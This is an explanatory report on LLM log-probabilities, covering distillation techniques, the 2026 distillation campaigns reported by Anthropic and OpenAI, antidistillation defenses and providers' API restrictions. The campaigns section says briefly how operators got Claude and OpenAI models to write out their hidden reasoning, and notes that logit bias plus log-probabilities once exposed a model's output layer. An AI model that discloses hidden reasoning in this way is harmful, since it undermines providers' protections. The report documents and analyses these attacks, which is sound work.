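### When the vocabularies differ

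A top-k list contains tokens from the teacher's vocabulary, but the student's tokenizer may split text differently. If the teacher represents "microwave" as one token and the student represents it as "micro" and "wave", the student has no single logit for the whole word to compare with the teacher's probability. Training on text avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer can split the teacher's reply.

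Boizard and colleagues proposed Universal Logit Distillation, which ignores the tokens' identities. It sorts both distributions from most to least likely and adds up the differences at each rank r:

$$L_{\text{sorted}} = \sum_r \left| p_{(r)} - q_{(r)} \right|$$

A student that gave B 0.654 and A 0.241 would have a loss of zero for these two tokens, even though it preferred the wrong one. The method therefore adds the ordinary text loss, as *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) explains in its overview of earlier work. That overview also describes MinED, which pairs each student token with the teacher token whose spelling is closest, and DSKD, which learns to translate between the two models' internal representations. DSKD can't work through an API that returns only text and log-probabilities.

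Likelihood matching, the paper's own method, compares stretches of text that begin and end at the same place in both tokenizations. Suppose the teacher gives "microwave" a probability of 0.30, while the student gives "micro" 0.5 and then "wave" 0.8. The student's probability for the whole word is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The method compares the teacher's distribution (0.30, 0.70) with the student's (0.40, 0.60), where the second number in each covers every other continuation.

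An API that returns the log-probability of each written token already supplies the teacher's log-probability for a stretch of text, so no top-k list is needed. However, according to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), the student can't learn from one number per stretch which other tokens to consider. The paper also criticizes methods that compare only shared tokens or short continuations, because the rest of the student's vocabulary then gets no signal.

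*CSD* (2026) recovers some of the alternatives. Suppose the teacher writes numbers digit by digit, while the student has a single token for each three-digit number. If the teacher's text contains "120", the method keeps the digits 1 and 2 and varies the last one, which gives the teacher's probabilities for ten student tokens, 120 to 129. A top-20 list at the last position could contain all ten digits.

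### When the teacher scores the student's text

All these methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote or that already existed. When the student later writes by itself, it may make an early mistake that the teacher would never make and then have no training for what follows. On-policy distillation avoids this by training on the student's own text. The student writes a reply, the teacher computes the log-probability of each token in it, and training makes tokens more or less likely depending on how the two models' values compare. The loss that Thinking Machines use is the reverse KL divergence:

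$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\right]$$

If the student generated E with a probability of 0.20, its log-probability for E would be -1.61. The teacher's is -5.42, so the penalty is the difference, 3.8. When the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the student does, the student receives a small reward instead.

In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

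#### Savings with open-weight teachers

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 replies from a larger reasoning model, which brought its score to 60% on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. They extrapolated that training on text alone would have taken about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. The on-policy stage took 9 times less computing, or 30 times less if generating the teacher's text is counted. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation, and on-policy training began only after the student had learned from the 400,000 replies.

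The Qwen team had reported a similar reduction in compute compared with reinforcement learning, which typically gives one reward for a whole reply. Reinforcement learning raised a student's AIME'24 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it remains unclear when scoring every token improves a reasoning model and when it makes it worse.

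#### Why a top-k list is not enough

On-policy distillation requires scoring access, the ability to get the teacher's log-probabilities for specified tokens, because the tokens come from the student. A top-k list contains only the teacher's most likely tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL*, a top-k version of forward KL compares the models on the teacher's most likely tokens, while a top-k version of reverse KL compares them on the student's. If the student's most likely tokens are D and E but the teacher's list contains only A and B, the values needed for reverse KL are missing.

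A developer could approximate scoring by sending the teacher the student's reply in steps, adding one token per request, and reading the top-k list for the next position. This works only if the API lets the user supply the start of the model's reply, and the method gives no exact value for a token outside the list. It would also be slow. Thinking Machines' run used about 77,000 prompts with four replies each. At 1,000 tokens per reply, scoring them this way would take about 300 million requests. A developer with the teacher's weights would need one pass of the teacher per reply.

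### On-policy training from text alone

A student can also learn from its own replies when the teacher returns only text, but the developer then has to build the feedback from that text. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the feedback must contain useful guidance from the teacher's replies and, unlike stored examples, apply to what the current student writes.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the student's replies from the teacher's. The student earns a reward for replies that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's, and the discriminator keeps training as the student improves. In the main result, the student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, became comparable to its teacher, the closed model GPT-5-Chat, on a set of chat prompts. The method consistently beat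 ordinary training on the teacher's text.

GPT-4o graded the replies, so the result mainly measures how highly another model rated the student's chat answers. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which students learned a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. *SODA* (2026) reports that the discriminator method is unstable in training and uses too much memory, and proposes a less resource-intensive substitute that needs no additional models or continuous sampling from the student.

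The teacher can also grade the student's replies in words or numbers. These grades are much less detailed than per-token log-probabilities, but any chat API can return them. At least one laboratory appears to have used a closed model this way.

### What the reported campaigns collected

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described larger campaigns. The table combines the two reports.

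| Company | When | Exchanges | What it collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grades against a rubric, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis and computer vision, and later reasoning |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
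| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning written out before the answer, on software and long agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Replies to its own customers' requests, and hidden reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Replies to its own customers' requests, and hidden reasoning |

All of this material is text. By grading answers against rubrics, Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning, which is the crude form of on-policy feedback that a text-only API allows. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write its reasoning inside tags before answering, then trained its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek sought the reasoning that the API hides. Claude returns a reference to this reasoning, and the companies saved the reference, sent it back in a new session,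 and got Claude to write out the original reasoning.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) similarly reports that operators had been trying since July to extract its models' protected reasoning. They manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. According to Just Security, OpenAI had told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees systematically harvested its models' output.

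Almost all the figures come from the companies that made the accusations, and they change over time. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported nearly 29 million exchanges from April to June. Anthropic's September figure for May to July was about five times as high. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have found more of it.

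Three US agencies backed the accusations in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released later.

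*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian says distillation is widely used across the industry and sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. His argument concerns legitimacy and motive more than what data the companies collected. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate when a developer has permission.

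### Whether withholding log-probabilities stops copying

Evidence from open-weight and closed teachers suggests that withholding a model's probabilities does not prevent copying, because a student can learn from the model's text. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight reasoning model whose reasoning anyone can read. Thinking Machines report that students trained on 800,000 text examples from it reached 55.5% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 69.7% (Qwen2.5-14B) on AIME'24. A later 8-billion-parameter student, also trained on text, reached 86%.

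Log-probabilities mainly reduce the computing needed to copy a model. The largest measured saving, the 9 to 30 times less computing that Thinking Machines found, required scoring access, which top-k output on a chat API doesn't provide. The gains that Anshumann and colleagues measured also came from a teacher scoring existing text. Removing top-20 lists from a chat API therefore hinders copying less than either result might suggest. None of these studies compared a student trained on a closed API's top-20 lists with one trained on the same replies as plain text, so how much the lists help is unknown.

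A well-funded company can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about 75 times the 2 million prompts that Thinking Machines estimated it would take to reach 70% from text. The comparison is loose, since one agent task can take many exchanges, but it suggests that the amount of text was not the obstacle. The cost of the extra text could matter a great deal to a university group with a few thousand dollars.

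Hidden reasoning seems to be a greater obstacle to training a student model than missing log-probabilities. A reasoning trace shows the student the steps that lead to the final answer. The companies in Anthropic's report put considerable effort into obtaining these traces, and one laboratory tried more than 12,000 different requests to find out which would work. Hiding the reasoning doesn't protect everything, though, because GPT-5-Chat's final replies were enough to improve a student's chat answers.

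Nobody outside the companies has measured how much the campaigns improved the resulting models. Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but the September report gives no figures for those gains.

### Making the text itself less useful

A provider that has to return text can try to make the text bad for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani and colleagues change the probabilities from which the teacher samples its reasoning. The new distribution has the form

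$$\tilde{p}_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_i}{T} + \lambda \Delta_i\right)$$

where Δ_i estimates how much training on token i would harm a student and λ sets the strength. In effect, the provider applies a logit bias of its own, with new values at every position. If the correction added 1 to C's logit in the five-token example, C's probability would rise from 0.089 to 0.209.

The provider doesn't know which student model the copier will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. It shifts the small model's weights slightly in the direction that makes its answers to a set of test problems worse, then checks which tokens become more likely. Training on those tokens should make a real student's answers worse too.

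The method also harms the teacher's answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered students' accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Ordinary customers would get these less accurate answers too if the provider applied the method to everyone. The protection also may not last, because *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a copier can undo such defenses by training the student further with reinforcement learning.

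The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter replies only for users suspected of distillation. This would spare most customers, but a developer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. The altered replies would look like an unannounced change of model to someone monitoring the endpoint.

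## How providers have restricted log-probabilities

OpenAI began restricting log-probabilities years before it and Anthropic reported the distillation campaigns of 2026. Its older completions API had a setting called "echo", which repeated the user's prompt at the start of the reply. A user who turned on echo and requested log-probabilities received a value for every token of the prompt, and could therefore score any text. OpenAI stopped allowing this combination in 2023. By the end of that year, its chat models also returned log-probabilities, but only for tokens they had generated.

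The loss mainly affected researchers who compare the probabilities of fixed texts, for example in benchmarks that measure which of several complete sentences has the highest probability under a model.

### Changes after the 2024 disclosure

After Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that logit bias and log-probabilities together exposed a model's output layer, OpenAI kept both features but stopped applying the bias to the log-probabilities it returns. In the five-token example with k = 2 and a bias of 10 on E, the API used to return -0.010 for E and -5.010 for A. The model still writes E about 99% of the time, but the API now returns -0.424 for A and -1.424 for B, the same values as without the bias.

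This separation could have given users another way to get a hidden token's log-probability. The API also reports a value for the token it has just written, so a user could force the hidden token with a large bias and then read its unbiased log-probability. The API prevents this by returning a placeholder of -9999.0 for tokens outside the top 20. It is unclear whether OpenAI introduced the placeholder for that purpose.

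OpenAI did not shorten the lists in response. Carlini and colleagues worked with five log-probabilities per position, while Hsiao gives a maximum of 20 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ordinary users therefore seem to have ended the year with longer lists but no way to add hidden tokens to them.

Carlini and colleagues report that Google also changed its API after the disclosure, but how it did so is less clear. Google can't have withdrawn log-probabilities altogether, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still returned up to 20 per position in June 2025.

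### Reasoning models and the effort setting

The larger restriction came with reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 returned no log-probabilities. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released four months later, returned up to 20, so at that point availability depended on the type of model, not its age.

This became a problem for many more developers in August 2025, when GPT-5, a reasoning model, became OpenAI's main model. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer described using log-probabilities to judge a model's answers based on retrieved documents. Moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to gpt-5-mini meant giving that up. Someone replied that gpt-5-chat, a non-reasoning variant, returned no log-probabilities either.

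OpenAI restored log-probabilities in a limited form with GPT-5.1, in November 2025. Developers can set a model's reasoning effort, which controls how many reasoning tokens it generates before it replies, and GPT-5.1 accepted "none" as a setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return log-probabilities only at this setting, and requests for them at any other setting cause an error. Older GPT-5 models reject all such requests.

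GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort was "none", so a developer who left the setting alone could still get log-probabilities. With GPT-5.5, in April 2026, the default became "medium", according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. If GPT-5.5 kept GPT-5.2's rule that log-probabilities are available only with reasoning off, the same request would have failed until the developer set the effort to "none".

#### Conflicting reports on the length of the lists

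Hsiao found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five alternatives per token, down from 20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Developers who tested the API got less consistent results. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one reported that requests to GPT-5.2 had begun to fail within the previous few days, even with reasoning off. Another could not reproduce that failure but found that GPT-5.1 worked with requests for up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for any request for more than one.

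A later post in the thread reported that a request for 20 alternatives now succeeded on GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. The post did not include the successful response, and OpenAI warns that the API may return fewer alternatives than requested, so the post is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 returned all 20.

Some of the failures were probably faults rather than policy, because the requests returned a general server error with advice to try again. A deliberate restriction normally returns a message that the request is not allowed. The limit of five could be a fault or a policy. It may have been a real limit when Hsiao ran the tests and changed afterwards.

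In the Responses API, the user must ask for log-probabilities in one setting and give the length of the list in another. According to the thread, when a request contained only the length, all four models replied normally but returned no log-probabilities and no error, which could easily mislead a developer.

### Support by model

The GPT-6 family follows the rule for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove every log-probability setting from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so under the documented rule those two can't return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* confirms that the model's lowest reasoning effort is "low".

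Developers who upgrade from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol lose access to log-probabilities. OpenAI recommends that those who used the "none" reasoning setting switch to "low", which keeps reasoning short but still doesn't allow log-probabilities.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, described in its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its model for the hardest projects. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the API rejects effort "none" for this model too. If OpenAI still provides log-probabilities only at that effort level, GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't return them. OpenAI's general API reference still listed the log-probability settings that month, but it covers many models besides the newest ones.

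The table gives the release date of each model, except in the first two rows, which give the year of the change.

| Date | Model or feature | Log-probabilities | Longest list per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's "echo" setting | No longer returned for the prompt | |
| 2024 | OpenAI's logit bias | Returned, but no longer affected by the bias | |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (this version) | Yes | 20 |
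| December 2024 | o1 | No | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | No | |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Only with reasoning off | At least 5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | No | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off | 5 in Hsiao's tests |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning off | 5 in Hsiao's tests, possibly 20 later |
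| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | 20 in OpenAI's general reference |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably not | |
| All releases that Hsiao covers | Claude | No | |

Hsiao dates Google's withdrawal to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main text but to Gemini 3.0 Pro in the appendix. The table follows the appendix, which goes through the releases one by one. Google's withdrawal went further than OpenAI's, since OpenAI still offered log-probabilities on some models to developers who turned reasoning off.

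The comparison predates Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Claude's record makes a change in Fable 5.2 seem unlikely, but Google has already reversed its position once, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of what Gemini 4 allows.

The evidence for Grok and the Chinese APIs is older. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring in 2025 included xAI and DeepSeek endpoints, so those endpoints must have returned log-probabilities at the time. Both companies have since released new models, which may not return them, since OpenAI's support has changed between releases.

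### Logit bias

Some APIs have offered log-probabilities or logit bias but not both. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned log-probabilities, but Google's API had no logit bias setting. Developers reported that gpt-5-chat accepted a logit bias but returned no log-probabilities. Claude has offered neither feature.

The documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models leaves unclear whether they support logit bias. The guides for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 list the settings that fail when the model reasons, but logit bias is not among them. Microsoft's list of unsupported settings on Azure does include it and makes no exception for reasoning effort "none", although the same page explains how to turn reasoning off on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Microsoft may have simplified its list, or Azure may be stricter than OpenAI's own API. A developer who depends on logit bias would have to test it on each model and service.

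### How many endpoints return log-probabilities

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter. Of these, 164 (about 23%) returned log-probabilities, in lists of 5 to 20 values.

This figure is a share of endpoints, not of usage. An open-weight model hosted by ten companies counts ten times, while a closed model with far more users may count once. The figure also predates GPT-6 and Gemini 3, so it doesn't reflect some of the restrictions in the table.

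OpenRouter lists many hosts of open-weight models, and those hosts can't protect a model's parameters by withholding log-probabilities, because anyone can download the weights. If a large part of the other 546 endpoints served open-weight models, secrecy can't fully explain the low share. Perhaps few customers ask for log-probabilities, or the hosts see too little benefit in supporting them.

### Stated and inferred reasons

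The 2024 change is the clearest case of a restriction with a known cause, since OpenAI and Google made it in response to work by Carlini and colleagues. The threat of stolen parameters explains later restrictions less well. OpenAI had already dealt with the cheap form of the attack without removing the lists of top log-probabilities. Ellis and colleagues' method, which needs no logit bias, costs far more and gives only a rough estimate of a model's width.

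OpenAI has published rules for its later restrictions, but its guides give no reasons for them. The error messages quoted in the forum don't give any either. One reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and another is a notice that the model does not allow the request. The changelog has no entry about log-probabilities from mid-January to early August 2026, when GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were released. Google and Anthropic do not appear to have explained their decisions either, so the explanations below are inferences.

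#### Hidden reasoning

Providers want to keep their models' raw reasoning hidden. Microsoft warns Azure customers that trying to extract it by any means other than the official summaries may violate its acceptable use policy and lead to suspension. Log-probabilities for the reasoning tokens would reveal this text because each value is returned with its token.

A provider that hides a model's reasoning can still return log-probabilities for the answer alone. These could in principle reveal information about the reasoning, as they do about hidden prompts, but the methods for recovering prompts needed far longer lists of log-probabilities. A list of 20 tokens after several thousand tokens of reasoning would probably reveal very little.

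Google's practice also counts against this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers and returned log-probabilities anyway, so the two features can coexist.

#### Copying

Providers may also want to make their models harder to distill. This explains Google's complete withdrawal better than OpenAI's rule. A company worried mainly about copying would have reason to remove log-probabilities from all its strong models, but OpenAI kept offering them on GPT-6 Sol. Still, OpenAI may have cared more about protecting Astra, or answers that follow from reasoning.

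#### Engineering cost

OpenAI's rule also covers temperature and top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. Neither setting reveals anything about the reasoning or helps much with copying the model. If all three restrictions have the same cause, it is therefore more likely to be technical. For instance, OpenAI may generate text differently when a model reasons, or may test its reasoning models with only one set of sampling settings.

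Returning log-probabilities also takes some work, because the server has to collect and send them. If the user requests the top 20 at each position, a reply of 1,000 tokens comes with 20,000 entries. The failures on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 suggest that even a company with OpenAI's resources can have trouble keeping the feature working from one model to the next. None of this explains why gpt-5-chat, which doesn't reason, reportedly returned no log-probabilities.

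A forum user theorized that OpenAI had been running a second, artificial softmax to produce log-probabilities that hide special tokens and mask unlikely ones, and had probably abandoned it. The masking matches the documented placeholder, but there is no evidence for the rest of the theory.

#### Little meaning after reasoning

A provider might also consider log-probabilities misleading, because reasoning inflates the probability of the answer. OpenAI's rule fits this explanation well, because it permits log-probabilities exactly when this problem doesn't arise.

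Poor calibration would justify a warning about log-probabilities more than a ban on them. Users who want to detect changes in a model don't need calibrated values. OpenAI already publishes instructions for many settings that developers can misuse.

These explanations could all be true. A provider could easily drop a feature that few customers use, that can mislead them, that takes work to maintain and that might help a competitor, even if none of these reasons were enough on its own.

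### Access for auditors and researchers

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies will miss important problems. They class sampling probabilities as grey-box access, a middle category that also includes limited views of a model's internal activity. White-box access, or full access to the weights, lets the auditor search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study how the model works, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. They also ask for information from outside the model, such as its training methods and the developer's internal test results.

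Restoring the top-20 list would be a small concession by this standard, since it would not let an auditor do most of what Casper and colleagues have in mind. But it would require no new institution or security arrangement, because providers have already offered the list to the public on many models for years.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed the kinds of access used in published safety research and interviewed researchers about their needs. They found that insufficient access often limits research, but that the level needed varies greatly between fields. They recommended that providers offer research APIs that give each project the minimum access it needs.

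Hsiao could compare stated confidence with log-probabilities only on GPT models, again because log-probabilities for other models weren't available. Outside researchers can't use the public APIs to check whether the result holds for Google's and Anthropic's latest models.

#### Whether vetted access is enough

Researchers may not need log-probabilities to be a public feature. A provider could give them to approved auditors under a contract and withhold them from everyone else, including competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks, such as controlled interfaces, secure sites and confidentiality agreements. This arrangement seems reasonable for research on a model's abilities or calibration, and auditors could receive far more than 20 values per token.

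Access for approved auditors works less well for checking what customers receive. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster and that the model and its weights were unchanged. A customer who had recorded log-probabilities beforehand could look for a shift in the model's output. A small shift would not contradict OpenAI, since different serving software can change the rounding. An approved auditor with a separate endpoint could confirm only that this endpoint had stayed the same. To test the public service, the auditor needs access that looks like any other customer's.

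Vetting also gives the provider a say in who examines its products. The provider can reject critics, take months to approve an application, or restrict publication. Other researchers need their own approval to repeat the work. An independent body could make these decisions instead, but someone would have to create it, and the process might still be too slow for a small university group studying a model that the provider replaces within months.

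A provider could reduce the conflict by limiting public access to log-probabilities instead of removing it. Change detection needs only the first token of a reply, so an API could return a short list of log-probabilities for that token only. Such lists would be nearly useless for training a student model. If the API calculated them before applying any logit bias, they would also add little to the risk of someone extracting the output layer.

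The proposal would work less well for reasoning models. The reasoning before the first visible token can differ between requests, so that token's log-probability would vary much more than from rounding alone. An auditor would therefore need many more requests to detect a small change. Prompts that trigger little or no reasoning might help, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### What users lost and what they can use instead

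Developers who relied on log-probabilities as a confidence score have several options, each with a drawback. The simplest is to turn off reasoning on a model that allows it, which lets them keep using log-probabilities but may lower accuracy on difficult questions.

A developer can also split the work between two requests. GPT-6.1 Terra could first answer a question at medium effort. The developer would then send Terra the question and answer in a second request at effort "none", ask whether the answer is correct, and read the log-probability of "yes". This avoids the near-certainty that reasoning produces, because the second request doesn't include the reasoning. The same method works for an answer from GPT-6 Astra, although the log-probability still comes from Terra. Developers would have to measure the accuracy of either version on their own data.

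Asking the model to state its confidence works on every API, and for some judging tasks on recent models it may be the better choice even where log-probabilities are available. Hsiao recommends it partly because API support for log-probabilities has become so unreliable. Software that depends on them may need changes with each new model, while a prompt that asks for a number needs no particular API setting.

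Sampling several replies also works everywhere but gets expensive with the strongest models, whereas a log-probability would come with the first answer at no extra charge. TrustList gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, so an answer of 1,000 tokens, including reasoning, costs $0.04, and ten cost $0.40. For 100,000 questions, sampling ten answers instead of one adds $36,000, or half that if the developer can wait for the cheaper batch service.

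#### The Decisions API

OpenAI's closest replacement is the Decisions API, which it made generally available in October 2026. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, the API gives three types of answer about text, images or structured data. A "predicate" returns the probability that a condition is true, a "choice" selects one of the developer's options, and a "score" rates the input against the ordered levels of a rubric. One request can contain up to 400 questions.

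These types cover much of what developers did with logit bias and top-k lists. A choice replaces boosting each label with logit bias, and a score serves a similar purpose to G-Eval. The monitoring company Datadog uses the API to rate the risk of commands that AI agents propose.

The API returns a judgment about an input but no information about the individual tokens of a longer text. It can't show that a model was unsure of the year in an otherwise confident sentence unless the developer extracts the year and asks about it. Developers also can't use it to monitor GPT-6 Astra or to train a student model on Astra's distributions, because it runs on GPT-6 Luna.

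The API's probabilities may also be rounded. Willison asked whether a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so if the probability came from a softmax, the API must have rounded it. Rounding makes no difference for a yes-or-no decision but could matter for ranking very unlikely cases.

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the only full substitute for users who need the distributions themselves. A developer who runs one can read every log-probability, score any text, add any bias and keep the same version for as long as necessary. This restores the access that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 and the access lost since, but the developer has to pay for and maintain the hardware.

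Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is easier than running one's own copy, but the company decides how many log-probabilities to return. The 164 endpoints on OpenRouter returned at most 20 per token, the same limit as OpenAI's API. The company may also change the model, but a developer can check for this by comparing the returned log-probabilities with those from a downloaded copy of the weights, which customers of closed models cannot do.

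An open-weight model can also assign probabilities to text that a closed model wrote. These may help to flag odd passages, but they do not measure the closed model's confidence. An open-weight model that has not learned an obscure fact will give it a low probability even if the closed model gave it a high one.
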